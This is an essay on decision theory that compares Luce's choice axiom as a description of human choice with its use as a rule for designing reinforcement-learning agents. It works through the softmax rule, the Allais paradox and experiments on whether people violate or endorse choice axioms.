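# Choice axioms as norms: Luce's axiom as a description of people and as a rule for agents

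## What does it mean to use a choice axiom as a norm?

A choice axiom is a condition on how an agent's choices from different sets of options must relate to each other. In the 1950s, the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed the best-known axiom for choices that involve chance. Roughly, it requires the odds of choosing one option over another to stay the same whatever other options are available. Luce mainly wanted to describe how people choose, but other writers have since used related axioms as rules for how agents should choose, most explicitly Pitis (2026) in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*.

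Silviu Pitis works on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards which actions to take. His paper starts from a short list of axioms, one of them a stronger version of Luce's, and derives a standard rule for picking actions at random. He notes briefly that Luce "seeks to model human choice", while he uses his own axioms "prescriptively to constrain what an agent should do at choice nodes".

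A choice axiom faces different objections as a norm than as a description. If adding cocoa to a menu changes people's odds of choosing tea over coffee, Luce's axiom describes those people badly. The same finding is little evidence against the axiom as a rule for agents, because a rule can be good even if people break it. But anyone who proposes the rule must give a reason to follow it, which a psychologist using the axiom to describe people doesn't have to do.

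### Menus, nodes and choice rules

A small decision tree will help define the terms. A commuter learns before leaving for work whether the trains are on strike, which happens one day in ten. She can take the car, the train or the bus on an ordinary day, but only the car or the bus on a strike day. On a scale of how good each trip is for her, the train is worth 2 and the bus 1. Driving is a gamble, worth 4 if the road is clear and 0 if she gets stuck in a jam.

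| Node | Who or what selects | Branches |
|---|---|---|
| Strike | the environment | ordinary day (probability 9/10), strike day (1/10) |
| Ordinary day | the commuter | car, train (2), bus (1) |
| Strike day | the commuter | car, bus (1) |
| Traffic, after "car" on either day | the environment | clear road (4, probability 3/4), jam (0, probability 1/4) |

The car's expected value is therefore 3/4 × 4 + 1/4 × 0 = 3. The strike and the traffic are chance nodes, where what happens next is random with given probabilities. The two mornings are choice nodes, where the agent chooses from a set of options called the menu.

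A choice rule gives, for every menu, the probability that the agent chooses each option in it. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2020), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, write p(a, A) for the probability of choosing option a from menu A. Someone who always drives also has a choice rule, which gives driving probability 1.

From the outside, a choice node with a random choice rule can look just like a chance node. Suppose the commuter drives on half of ordinary days and takes the train on the rest, while her colleague's employer tosses a coin every morning and sends either a car or a train ticket. Their travel records could be identical. Pitis builds his argument on the fact that the commuter, unlike her colleague, can depart from her habit if she has reason to.

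### Two conditions on menus and one on lotteries

Contraction consistency requires that if an agent may choose an option from a menu, she may still choose it when other options drop out. Suppose the commuter always drives on ordinary days. When a strike removes the train, driving must still be an option she may choose. If she instead takes the bus on every strike day, with the roads no worse than usual, she violates the condition, because losing a train she never takes has moved her from the car to the bus.

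The weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP) asks for more. Write Γ(A) for the set of options that the agent may choose from A. In the version that Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues trace to the economist Kenneth Arrow, if B is part of A and at least one option in Γ(A) is still present in B, then

Γ(B) = Γ(A) ∩ B.

Under the weak axiom, the options a person may choose from a smaller menu are exactly those she might have chosen from the larger one that are still available. For example, a commuter might always drive on ordinary days, but sometimes drive and sometimes take the bus when a strike stops the trains. She satisfies contraction consistency because the car is still a possible choice, but she violates the weak axiom because the bus has become one too. If she always took the train on ordinary days, neither condition would limit her choice during a strike, because the only option she might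 have chosen would be unavailable.

An agent who satisfies the weak axiom on every finite menu behaves as if she ranked all the options, with ties allowed, and picked one of the highest-ranked options available. The ranking does not determine how often she picks each of the tied options. For example, a commuter might drive on 60% of ordinary days, take the train on 30% and take the bus on 10%. The weak axiom allows her to take the bus on 90% of days when the trains are on strike. Luce's axiom rules this out because it requires the odds of car to bus to stay at six to one.

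VNM Independence is a different sort of condition, in spite of its name. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, used it to show when an agent's preferences amount to maximising expected utility. The objects it compares are lotteries. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states it, if an agent finds B at least as good as A, then for any C and any probability p she must find

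{p B, (1 − p) C} at least as good as {p A, (1 − p) C}.

If the commuter prefers the car to the bus, she must also prefer a coin toss between the car and a day off to a coin toss between the bus and a day off. The day off is a possible outcome of either toss, and both choices are between two options. In contraction consistency, the third item is instead an option that she could have chosen before it was removed from the menu.

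A well-known case pulls the conditions apart. The French economist Maurice Allais devised choices like the following in the early 1950s. One of a hundred tickets decides the prize:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2500 | $2400 |
| L2 | $2400 | $2400 | $2400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2400 | $2400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1, because L2 is a sure thing, and L3 to L4, because they may well end up with nothing either way. Together these preferences violate Independence, because the last column is the same within each pair, and without that column the two pairs are identical. Yet a person who ranks the lotteries L2, L1, L3, L4 and always picks the highest-ranked one on the menu satisfies the weak axiom. Conversely, someone who picks the option with the higher expected value from any two, but the second highest from any three,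 can satisfy Independence in her pairwise preferences while violating contraction consistency.

The confusion is easy to make because writers use "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for both Arrow's condition on menus and Luce's condition on odds. For that reason, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues avoid the label for Luce's condition. The separation matters for Pitis because he applies VNM Independence only to randomness from the environment, and places axioms like Luce's on what the agent does at choice nodes.

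### Describing, idealising and advising

Bell, Raiffa and Tversky, in *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making*, distinguish three uses of a model of choice. A descriptive model is about how people do choose. A normative model is about how an ideally rational agent would choose, one free of confusion, regret and limits on calculation. Prescriptive analysis is about what a particular person, with her actual abilities and worries, should do to choose better. They acknowledge that other authors use "normative" and "prescriptive" interchangeably, and they separate the words only for their own chapter. The distinction is useful because each use has its own test. A description is tested by its fit with observed choices, a norm by its adequacy as an ideal of rational choice, and a prescription by its practical help to the decision maker.

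Normative, descriptive and prescriptive approaches treat violations of stochastic dominance differently. One lottery stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching each prize level, and a better chance for at least one level. People sometimes choose the dominated lottery. Bell and colleagues would fault a normative theory for permitting such choices. A descriptive theory has to explain them, and a prescriptive analyst looks for ways to make them rarer.

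Evidence about an axiom is easiest to recognise when the axiom is used as a description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) reports that 17 of 29 subjects in an experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky showed the Allais pattern. This pattern violates Independence, so the axiom fails as a description of those subjects.

Using a choice axiom as a norm requires an argument that agents should follow it. The usual example is the money pump argument for transitivity, the principle that someone who finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, must find C at least as good as A. Suppose an agent accepts the first two comparisons but strictly prefers A to C. She starts with A, is willing to swap it for B and then B for C, and will pay a little to get A back. Each trade agrees with her preferences, but she ends up with A and less money. Because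 the argument is that she does worse by her own standards, surveys of how people choose can't refute it. It can fail only if one of its steps fails, such as the assumption that she will make every trade she finds acceptable.

It is less clear than the division suggests whether data can count against a norm. Allais thought they could. He held that if we have independent grounds to call people rational, their behavior is evidence about what rationality permits, and he concluded that it permits violations of Independence. At a Paris symposium in 1952, he elicited such preferences from the statistician Leonard Savage, whose theory ruled them out. On reflection, Savage decided that he had made a mistake comparable to a logical inconsistency, and he changed his preferences instead of his axioms.

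His reply suggests another test, which is whether people still break an axiom after they have seen the conflict and thought about it. Kenneth MacCrimmon tried this on experienced business executives in the 1960s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they tended to correct their violations of transitivity and dominance but were much more attached to preferences of the Allais kind. I doubt that this refutes Independence, but it weakens any defence that relies on the axiom being obvious to anyone who considers it.

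Prescriptive use is different, and Bell and colleagues illustrate it with a medical example. Of 100 lung cancer patients who have treatment A, 10 die during treatment, 20 more within the first year and 32 more within five years, while 38 live longer. For treatment B the figures are 0, 21, 53 and 26. In experiments, 61% of subjects preferred B when the figures were presented as deaths, and 37% did when the same figures were presented as survival.

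To help a hypothetical Ms Jones past this, the analyst has her imagine 100 balls, each with one label for her fate under A and another for her fate under B. The labels can match on 78 of the balls. The analyst sets those aside, as VNM Independence allows, leaving 22. Under A, 10 of them mean death in treatment and 12 mean more than five years of life. Under B, one means death within the first year and 21 mean death between the first year and the fifth. To simplify the question, the analyst then makes A slightly worse and B slightly better, and asks whether she would give up a certain one to five years of life for an even chance of death in treatment or more than five years. If she would, she should prefer A in the original problem.

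The axiom here is a tool, and whether it works depends on what matters to Ms Jones. She might ask whether she will learn what the other label on her ball said, because she would care about what she missed. If so, the reduced problem leaves out part of what matters to her, and the analyst may have talked her into a preference she does not hold.

### Any rational agent, or an agent worth building

Pitis has in mind an agent that somebody designs, and "the agent should satisfy the axiom" can then mean two things. As a requirement of rationality, it means that any agent that violates the axiom is to that extent irrational, whoever made it and whatever it is for. As a rule of design, it means that someone who builds an agent for a given purpose has reason to build one that satisfies the axiom.

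A single convincing case of a rational agent who breaks the axiom would refute the claim that rationality requires it. The axiom could still be a good design rule if the agent being designed will never face such a case, or if the alternatives do worse overall. But anyone who defends it as a design rule has to state the purpose and compare the axiom with rival rules, which a defender of the rationality requirement doesn't have to do.

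Neither claim implies the other. Pitis points out that an axiom like Luce's lets an engineer add or remove an agent's actions without readjusting its relative preferences among the rest. That is a good reason to build an agent this way, but it gives us no reason to call a commuter irrational if her odds of choosing the car over the bus change during a strike.

An ideal of rationality may be poor advice for an agent with limited time. Bell and colleagues discuss satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for searching until one finds a good enough option. An adviser may believe the ideal is to maximise some complicated objective and still recommend satisficing, because nobody can write the objective down.

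In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the story, Ulysses can sail past the sirens unrestrained and choose later whether to stay on their island, or he can have himself tied to the mast and lose that later choice. Like a designer, he is deciding in advance what a future agent will be able to do, and he can judge the arrangement by whether the ship reaches Ithaca. That is a separate question from what it would be rational for an unbound Ulysses to choose once he hears the singing.

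Pitis's paper makes both claims, and the word "prescriptively" could apply to either. He wants to derive the choice rule from "normative first principles", which sounds like a requirement of rationality. But he also presents the axioms as a justification for a design choice, and recommends the rule only if they suit the domain, which they do not when several actions are near-duplicates. Such a condition is natural in a design rule but would need explaining in a requirement of rationality, perhaps by an argument that near-duplicates were never separate options.

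Pitis grants that the normative force of his theorem depends on how compelling its axioms are. The proof shows only that the choice rule follows from the axioms, so a reader who doubts that the odds between two options should stay fixed when the menu changes has no reason yet to accept the rule as a requirement of rationality. An engineer with the same doubts might still adopt the rule for an agent whose list of actions will keep growing.

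## What does Luce's choice axiom say, and was it only a description?

Luce's axiom connects a person's choices from a menu with her choices from part of that menu. Let A be the full menu, B a smaller menu inside it, and a an option in B. Write p(B, A) for the probability that she picks something in B when all of A is available, which is the sum of the probabilities of B's options. The axiom is

p(a, A) = p(a, B) × p(B, A).

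The commuter drives on 60% of days, takes the train on 30% and the bus on 10%. If B consists of the car and the train, she picks something in B with probability 0.9. The axiom then requires p(car, B) × 0.9 = 0.6, so when the buses stop running she must drive on 2/3 of days and take the train on 1/3.

The axiom restricts behaviour, even though it looks like the ordinary definition of conditional probability. From her record on days with all three options, we can calculate that she drives 0.6/0.9, or 2/3, of the times she takes either the car or the train. The axiom adds that she will also drive 2/3 of the time on days when there is no bus. She could easily break it, for instance by driving every day once the buses stop.

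### From the axiom to weights

Ratio independence follows in two steps. Take two options a and b that she sometimes chooses from A, and let B contain only those two. The axiom gives

p(a, A) = p(a, B) × p(B, A) and p(b, A) = p(b, B) × p(B, A).

Dividing the first equation by the second cancels p(B, A):

p(a, A) / p(b, A) = p(a, B) / p(b, B).

The odds of a over b are therefore the same on the full menu as when only those two are available.

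The converse also holds if every option has a nonzero probability on every menu. When the odds between options never depend on the menu, moving from menu B to menu A multiplies the probability of every option in B by the same factor. Those probabilities add up to 1 on menu B, so they add up to the factor on menu A. The factor is therefore p(B, A), as Luce's axiom requires.

Since the odds are fixed, a single number for each option is enough to describe all her choices. Give the bus a weight of 1, and give each other option a weight equal to its odds against the bus. The commuter's weights are then 6 for the car, 3 for the train and 1 for the bus. Writing v(a) for the weight of a, her probability of choosing it from any menu A is

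p(a, A) = v(a) / (sum of the weights of all options in A).

| Menu | Car | Train | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| No bus | 2/3 | 1/3 | – |
| No train | 6/7 | – | 1/7 |

Only the proportions matter, so weights of 60, 30 and 10 would describe the same person. Any positive weights satisfy the axiom, because the total weight of B cancels when we multiply a's share of B by B's share of A.

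The axiom is very restrictive. Describing an arbitrary choice rule for ten options takes 4,097 numbers, because the probabilities on each menu can be anything that adds up to 1, while describing a rule that satisfies Luce's axiom takes only nine. The axiom also determines how the probabilities change when a new option is added. If the commuter gets an electric bicycle with a weight of 10, she will cycle on half of all days and use each of the other three options exactly half as often as before.

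Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) point out in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* that real datasets usually contain neither all possible menus nor all possible pairs. A psychologist can therefore check the axiom only on the menus she has observed, while an engineer who programs an agent with fixed weights makes it true on every menu.

### From weights to the softmax rule

Every positive number is the exponential of some other number, so we can write each weight as v(a) = exp(α(a)). The choice probabilities become

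p(a, A) = exp(α(a)) / (sum of exp(α(b)) over all options b in A).

For the commuter, α is about 1.79 for the car, 1.10 for the train and 0 for the bus. Economists call this form the multinomial logit model. So far this only changes the notation, because α is the logarithm of a weight we worked out from her choices.

The softmax rule, also called the Boltzmann rule, replaces α(a) with β × the value of a, where the value comes from a source other than the choice frequencies. The parameter β controls how strongly value affects choice. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows, probability concentrates on the highest-valued option.

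That replacement is a further assumption, as the commuter's choices show. As before, the car is worth 3 to her, the train 2 and the bus 1. The steps in value are equal, so the softmax rule makes the odds of car over train the same as the odds of train over bus. Her actual odds are two to one for car over train and three to one for train over bus. Her choices satisfy Luce's axiom exactly, but no β makes the softmax rule fit them. Pitis rules out cases like hers with his stronger version of Luce's axiom, Policy IIA, under which the odds between two actions depend only on their difference in value.

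### Options that nobody chooses

The derivation of ratio independence divides by a probability, which must not be zero. Luce's standard model therefore assumes positivity, which means that a person offered any two options sometimes picks each one.

Together with the axiom, positivity implies that every option on a menu has a nonzero probability of being picked. Suppose she never picked a from some menu A. She must pick something from A, so some other option b has a positive probability. Then the probability of picking either a or b from A is above zero, and by positivity so is the probability of picking a when only a and b are available. By the axiom, p(a, A) is the product of these two probabilities, so it can't be zero.

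So under the model, she sometimes chooses even a terrible option. For this reason, Horan (2018), in *Threshold Luce Rules*, finds positivity unconvincing when one option's utility is tiny compared with all the others. The assumption is less of a problem in a description, because an option with a small probability may not appear in the data. Horan notes in *Extended Luce Rules* that Luce himself mentioned sample size as a possible reason for such zero frequencies. Positivity is much harder to accept as a norm, because it would require an agent to sometimes pick an option that is worse in every respect than another on the menu.

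Luce's 1959 version of the axiom addressed this in a second part, which he later described as "often ignored". If a person never picks x over some other option y, we can delete x from any menu that contains both without changing the probabilities of the remaining options. According to Horan, Luce's examples of x were a gamble less likely than y to yield a given prize and a bundle with less of every good than y.

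The second part of the 1959 axiom matters when someone never chooses one option over another. Suppose two taxi firms offer the commuter the same ride, one for $10 and the other for $15, and she never takes the $15 taxi when she can have the $10 one. She takes the train one day in three when the alternative is the $10 taxi, and two days in three when it is the $15 taxi. The axiom allows all of this. When the train and both taxis are available, she never takes the $15 taxi, and she still takes the train one day in three and the $10 taxi on the other days.

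In 1957, Luce had stated the axiom as the product formula alone, and that version rules her habits out. She never takes the dearer taxi from the full menu, because she never takes it over the cheaper one. But the formula also makes this zero probability equal to

p(dearer taxi, {train, dearer taxi}) × p({train, dearer taxi}, full menu).

The second factor is above zero because she sometimes chooses the train from the full menu, so the first must be zero. This means she can never choose the more expensive taxi over the train, even on days when the cheaper firm is closed.

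The 1959 version suits someone who can't reliably compare a train with a taxi and so doesn't notice a $5 difference when choosing between them. The 1957 version suits someone whose ties are transitive. If the train ties with the cheaper taxi, and the cheaper taxi beats the more expensive one, then the train also beats the more expensive one. According to Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, Luce analysed the 1957 version in a 1977 retrospective article that connected the axiom with rationality.

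The second part drew criticism early on. Luce and Patrick Suppes wrote in 1965 that the axiom treats zero probabilities in a "distinctly artificial manner". Horan disagrees, and proves that the full 1959 axiom, together with a transitivity condition from the same book, is equivalent to a simple two-stage procedure. The person first discards every option she can clearly see is inferior to another, then chooses among the rest in proportion to their weights. This makes the second part look much less arbitrary, though it does so within a model of people who see some differences and miss others.

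### What Luce wanted the axiom for

In his 1959 book, *Individual Choice Behavior*, Luce used the axiom mostly to describe behavior. Batchelder's (2012) obituary essay, *Duncan Luce 1925-2012*, lists the areas the book covers: scales built from paired comparisons, the relation between stimuli and sensations, signal detection, utility, and learning.

A psychologist could use the axiom to measure sensation. Suppose a listener hears two tones at a time and says which is louder. She picks tone 1 over tone 2 in 75% of trials, and tone 2 over tone 3 in 75%. The odds are three to one each time, so the axiom predicts odds of nine to one for tone 1 over tone 3, or 90% of trials. The logarithms of the weights then give a scale of loudness on which the three tones are equally spaced. The psychologist builds this scale from how often the listener confuses the tones, and can test it by having her compare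 tones 1 and 3.

Reading the axiom as a norm would be odd here. A listener who picks tone 1 over tone 3 in 97% of trials tells the tones apart more reliably than the axiom predicts, which doesn't make her irrational. If there is any ideal for her to aim at, it is to be right every time.

Luce's theory of utility has a similar basis. Horan reads it as a theory of error-prone discrimination, in which the lower an inferior option's utility, the less likely a person is to choose it by mistake. On that reading, the choice probabilities describe how often people make errors. Anyone who wanted to treat them as a norm would have to explain why a rational agent should make errors in those proportions, or why her random choices are not errors.

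Even as a description, the axiom was a starting point. Luce wanted a simple assumption with many testable consequences, so that when people departed from it, researchers could see which part to change. Batchelder writes that Luce did not propose it as the "correct theory" of choice. Later theorists added the similarity of options, context effects and response times, all of which Luce had deliberately left out.

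### A canon of rationality

In the 1977 article, Luce wrote that the axiom's greatest strength was perhaps as "a canon of probabilistic rationality". He called it a natural probabilistic version of Arrow's principle of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and a possible basis for "rational, probabilistic theories of social behavior". He gave this as one reason people continued to use it.

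These remarks count against a purely descriptive reading. A canon is a standard, and Luce ranked that role above the axiom's success in predicting choices. The comparison with Arrow also supports a normative reading, because Arrow's condition tests whether a set of choices is consistent.

Luce may have held this view from the start. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, who later proved a formal link between his axiom and Arrow's, trace the claim to page 6 of his 1957 work and page 9 of his 1959 book. According to Horan, Luce also derives ratio independence on page 9, where it would be natural to mention Arrow. But a comparison there could be about mathematical form rather than how people ought to choose. Luce's 1977 statement is better evidence, because in it he explicitly calls the axiom a canon of rationality.

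Even so, a canon of rationality is not in itself advice. Economists often assume that people are rational in order to predict what they will do, and "rational theories of social behavior" may be theories of that kind. Luce's remark makes the axiom part of an ideal of consistent choice, but it is not a recommendation that commuters choose at random or that engineers build agents that do.

Pattanaik and Barrett took up the suggestion in a report from 1985–86, which studies how a group should turn its members' random choice rules into a choice rule for the group. They assume that the members and the group all satisfy both Luce's axiom and regularity, the condition that adding options to a menu never makes an existing option more likely to be chosen. They do so because both conditions have intuitive appeal "as properties of rational probabilistic behaviour". This is a normative reason for using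 the axiom, but it depends on the reader sharing the intuition.

### Rational principles and plausible ones

Luce later separated what is rational from what people do with unusual care. Luce (1990), in *Rational Versus Plausible Accounting Equivalences in Preference Judgments*, examined subjective expected utility, the theory that people weigh the utility of each outcome by how likely they think it is. The paper is about preferences between gambles, so it can't show what he thought of the choice axiom. But it does show how he treated rational principles when he was building a descriptive theory. He found four in subjective expected utility and judged each by the evidence:

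| Principle | What it requires | Luce's verdict on it as a description |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | If a is at least as good as b, and b as c, then a is at least as good as c | Accurate enough as a first approximation |
| Monotonicity | Replacing an outcome with a better one improves a gamble | No compelling reason to reject it |
| Likelihood dominance | Making the better of two outcomes more likely improves a gamble | Suspect since a 1961 thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg |
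| Equivalence of framings | Gambles with the same outcomes under the same conditions are equally good | Doubtful beyond the simplest cases |

The last principle gives the paper its title. An accounting equivalence is a claim that two gambles are equally good because they yield the same outcomes under the same conditions, whatever the order of events. For example, if you win a prize when a coin lands heads and a die lands on six, it shouldn't matter which comes first. Luce accepted such equivalences as rational but doubted that people recognize any but the simplest.

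Luce used this to reinterpret the Allais pattern, which most writers took as evidence against monotonicity. He pointed out that experimenters had found the pattern only when they presented each gamble as a single list of outcomes and probabilities, not as a sequence of steps. The subjects may have respected monotonicity but failed to see that the two presentations were equivalent. The few experiments that kept the steps separate supported monotonicity.

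Luce then added an assumption that he described as "heuristic and descriptive, but irrational". He assumed that people value a gamble with gains and losses the same as two independent gambles held together, one with only the gains and the other with only the losses. The two forms are not equivalent. If the six faces of a die pay $10, $1, nothing, −$5, −$25 and −$100, a single roll can never both win $10 and lose $100, but someone who holds the two separate gambles can do both. Yet in an experiment from 1968 with simpler gambles, most subjects failed to distinguish the two forms.

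In 1990, Luce treated whether a principle is rational and whether it accurately describes people as separate questions. On this view, one can consistently call the choice axiom a canon of rationality and expect experiments to find exceptions to it.

Luce also wrote in the 1990 paper that when people can't detect small differences, it is far less clear that their indifference *should* be transitive. If he was right, the commuter in the two-taxi example who sometimes takes the more expensive taxi over the train may not be irrational, and the 1957 formula is too strict even as a norm.

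### How far the contrast holds

Pitis is right that Luce sought to model human choice, which was the axiom's main purpose in 1959, but by 1977 Luce was also recommending it as a standard of rationality. Pitis was therefore not the first to give a condition of this kind normative force. Pitis adds an agent to apply it to, whereas Luce's standard concerns what consistent random choice would look like in general.

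Using the axiom to design an agent doesn't require Luce's canon either. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), a paper on how to combine several objectives in one agent, assumes Luce's axiom to extend its results to agents that choose at random. Its reasons are "practical, rather than normative", and it acknowledges simple counterexamples to the axiom.

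In any case, Pitis could not justify the softmax rule by citing Luce alone. The commuter with weights of 6, 3 and 1 satisfies Luce's axiom, so to call her irrational, Pitis needs a separate argument that equal differences in value should produce equal odds.

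## Do people obey the axiom, and do they want to?

People often violate Luce's axiom. The best-known violations occur when a new option closely resembles, or is plainly worse than, one already on the menu.

### Similar options and decoys

In 1972, Amos Tversky tested how similarity between options affects choice. His subjects judged which square held the most dots, chose the most promising college applicant, and chose between gambles. In each task, two of the three options were alike. With the dots, the task most like the loudness comparisons in Luce's own work, the odds between two options stayed roughly constant when he added the third, as Luce's axiom requires. With the applicants and gambles, the added option took choices mainly from the one it resembled, as the economist Gérard Debreu had anticipated in a 1960 thought experiment.

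Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported a more surprising failure in 1982. They asked students to choose between products such as two beers, one cheaper and the other better. They then added a decoy that was worse than one of the beers but not clearly worse than the other. Few students chose the decoy, but a larger share chose the beer that was clearly better than it. Luce's axiom rules this out, because a new option adds its weight to the total and so reduces every other option's share.

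This result, called the attraction effect, depends on how experimenters present the options. In 2014, Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found it when they described products by numbers, such as a price and a quality score, but it mostly disappeared when people saw pictures of the products or tasted them. The effect is therefore a real exception to the axiom, but perhaps an uncommon one outside the laboratory.

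### Choosing a snack from a longer menu

Webb, Glimcher and Louie (2013), in *Rationalizing Context-Dependent Preferences*, tested whether the odds of choosing one good option over another depend on how good the rest of the menu is. Forty hungry subjects first stated the most they would pay for each of 30 snacks. They then made 250 choices, each from a menu of two snacks they had valued highly and one they had valued less. The researchers excluded the few trials in which a subject chose the third snack, and measured how often subjects chose the one they had valued more of the other two.

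When the third snack was worth little, subjects chose the better of the other two about 67% of the time, for a typical difference in value. This fell to 57% as the third snack improved, so the odds dropped from about 2:1 to 4:3. The odds rose again when the third snack was nearly as good as the others. Under Luce's axiom, the value of the third snack should not affect these odds.

The test is somewhat indirect, because no subject saw the same menu twice. The researchers had to estimate the odds by pooling choices between snacks with similar differences in price, which assumes that the prices reflect what mattered to the subjects. The effect also varied between people, and some showed little sign of it.

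Webb and colleagues explain the result by divisive normalisation, a process in which the brain scales down the value of each option according to the total value of the menu. In a simple version, an option worth v produces a signal of

v / (σ + ω × total value of the menu),

where σ and ω are constants. Suppose both constants are 1 and the two best snacks are worth 4 and 3. If the third is worth nothing, their signals differ by 1/8. If it is worth 2, they differ by only 1/10. Random noise in the brain stays the same size, so it reverses the comparison more often. The researchers argue that this is an efficient use of limited neurons, but their evidence that people break the axiom doesn't depend on that.

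In a second experiment, 30 subjects made 270 choices from menus of 2 to 12 snacks. They took their favourite 67% of the time from menus of two, but only 47% of the time from menus of twelve. Luce's axiom also predicts a fall, so this result alone doesn't violate it. A model with the same amount of noise on every menu predicted a smaller fall, from 72% to 57%, while the researchers' normalisation model predicted a fall from 69% to 49%. But the constant-noise model uses normally distributed noise and doesn't satisfy Luce's axiom either, so its poorer fit is weak evidence about the axiom, and the three-snack experiment is the better test.

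None of this refutes the axiom as a norm, because people can break a good rule. The subjects choosing among twelve snacks more often took one they had said was worth less to them, which looks more like a mistake than a reason to change the rule. A violation would count against the norm if the person had a good reason for it, and we can't tell from choice frequencies alone whether she did.

### Asking people whether they accept an axiom

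Experimenters can learn more about people's reasons by showing them an axiom and asking whether they accept it. Paul Slovic and Tversky did this in 1974 with the Allais problems. After each subject chose, they presented an argument for the other choice. Most subjects still violated Independence when they chose again.

The original study was small and used imaginary money. Humphrey and Kruse (2024), in *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?*, repeated the test with 147 subjects and real payments. They used the sure-thing principle, Savage's version of Independence, under which a person should ignore any circumstances in which two gambles pay the same. Violations again persisted after subjects saw the argument for the principle. Experience may reduce violations more than argument does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2006 study by Gijs van de Kuilen and Peter Wakker in which subjects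 violated Independence less often when they saw the results of their choices as they went along.

*When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) asked about six axioms, including one it calls independence of irrelevant alternatives. This axiom requires that a person who picks a lottery from a menu of three also picks it when one of the other two is removed. This is contraction consistency for someone who picks exactly one option each time, and it does not involve the odds of choosing one option over another.

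Their 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates, first decided whether they wanted each rule to choose for them. If the rule about irrelevant alternatives came up for payment, a subject picked one of three lotteries and would then receive one of two, including the one she had picked. If she had adopted the rule, she automatically got her original pick. Otherwise, she chose again from the pair. To check that subjects weren't agreeing to everything, the experimenters also offered the opposite of each axiom. The opposite of this one would always give her the other lottery in the pair.

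Next, the subjects chose among lotteries designed to tempt them into violations. For example, one menu contained these three:

| Lottery | Chance of a prize | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 20% | $10 |
| Gray | 40% | $6 |
| White | 20% | $7 |

White is a decoy for black because it offers the same chance of a smaller prize. A subject might choose black from this menu but gray when white was absent. If she had adopted the rule, the experimenters showed her that her choices conflicted with it. She could then change her choices, drop the rule, do both, or change nothing.

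The table below gives the results for three of the axioms and one opposite rule. The last three columns are shares of the violations by people who had adopted the rule. They do not always add up to 100%, because of rounding and because some people made changes that left a conflict or dropped the rule as well.

| Rule | Subjects who adopted it | Violations | Changed lottery choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
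|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 83% | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Opposite of irrelevant alternatives | 12% | 42 | 14% | 43% | 38% |
| Independence | 83% | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Consistency (always pick the same lottery from the same pair) | 85% | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |

Adopting an axiom didn't make subjects more likely to obey it. But when subjects who had adopted the rule about irrelevant alternatives saw that they had broken it, those who changed anything nearly always revised their choices rather than dropping the rule. By Nielsen and Rehbeck's definition, most of those violations were mistakes. The pattern was weaker for Independence, where subjects left almost half of the conflicts unresolved.

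Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed these data one axiom at a time. They found only two axioms, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity, whose violations subjects corrected clearly more often than violations of their opposites. The comparison for irrelevant alternatives involved only 35 people who had adopted and broken the axiom and 13 who had adopted and broken its opposite.

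They therefore ran a new online experiment on this axiom alone, with 451 Americans. As before, most subjects (78%) adopted it, but this time 51% also adopted its opposite. At least 29% must have adopted both, although the two rules always contradict each other. Subjects who had adopted and broken the axiom corrected an average of 21% of their violations by changing their lottery choices, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. In the original experiment, the figures were 71% and 17%. The difference between the axiom and its opposite is probably real, but subjects in the larger study left most violations uncorrected.

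### Whose agreement counts?

Allais treated the choices of reasonable people as evidence about norms, but only where argument could not settle the question. He accepted that a rational person must have consistent ends and use suitable means. In his view, this required a consistent ranking of lotteries and respect for stochastic dominance, but not Independence.

Mongin (2017) defends this use of experiments, in which the results help to show whether the subjects are rational. He discusses a few papers from the 1970s that followed Allais in looking for the reasons behind people's choices, and recommends the method to decision theorists today. On this approach, a violation by a thoughtful person who can explain it counts for more than one by someone who misread the question.

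Nielsen and Rehbeck counted everyone equally in their experiment, but a follow-up on Independence, with 500 people online, comes closer to Allais's test because it included puzzles whose tempting answers are wrong. When people with below-average puzzle scores saw that they had violated the axiom, they changed their lottery choices in 36% of cases and dropped the axiom in 17%. Those with above-average scores changed their choices in 27% and dropped the axiom in 30%, but the difference between the groups could easily be chance. If good scorers are Allais's reasonable people, what they did on reflection gives Independence no clear support. The puzzles are a crude test of rationality, though, and the researchers call this analysis only suggestive.

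The opposing view is that people can agree widely and still be wrong. Under the Condorcet jury theorem, a result in probability theory, whether a majority is good evidence depends on how likely each voter is to be right, which has to be established separately. If 101 people vote independently on a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. That falls to about 2% if each person has only a 40% chance, perhaps because the wrong answer sounds appealing.

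The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the jury theorem as a possible defence of Allais, but points out that choosing in line with Independence is hardly a vote for it. Nielsen and Rehbeck's method avoids this problem because their subjects vote on the rule itself, but the votes still need careful interpretation. In the replication, just over half of the subjects adopted a rule that would always give them the lottery they had passed over, and I doubt that anyone would call that rule a requirement of rationality just because a majority adopted it.

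I think these studies are better at testing whether an axiom is obvious than at establishing the axiom. Endorsement matters more directly to a designer whose agent will choose on people's behalf, because Nielsen and Rehbeck asked their subjects almost the same question, whether they wanted a rule to choose for them. One participant wrote that the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest to make, and changed them all to follow it.

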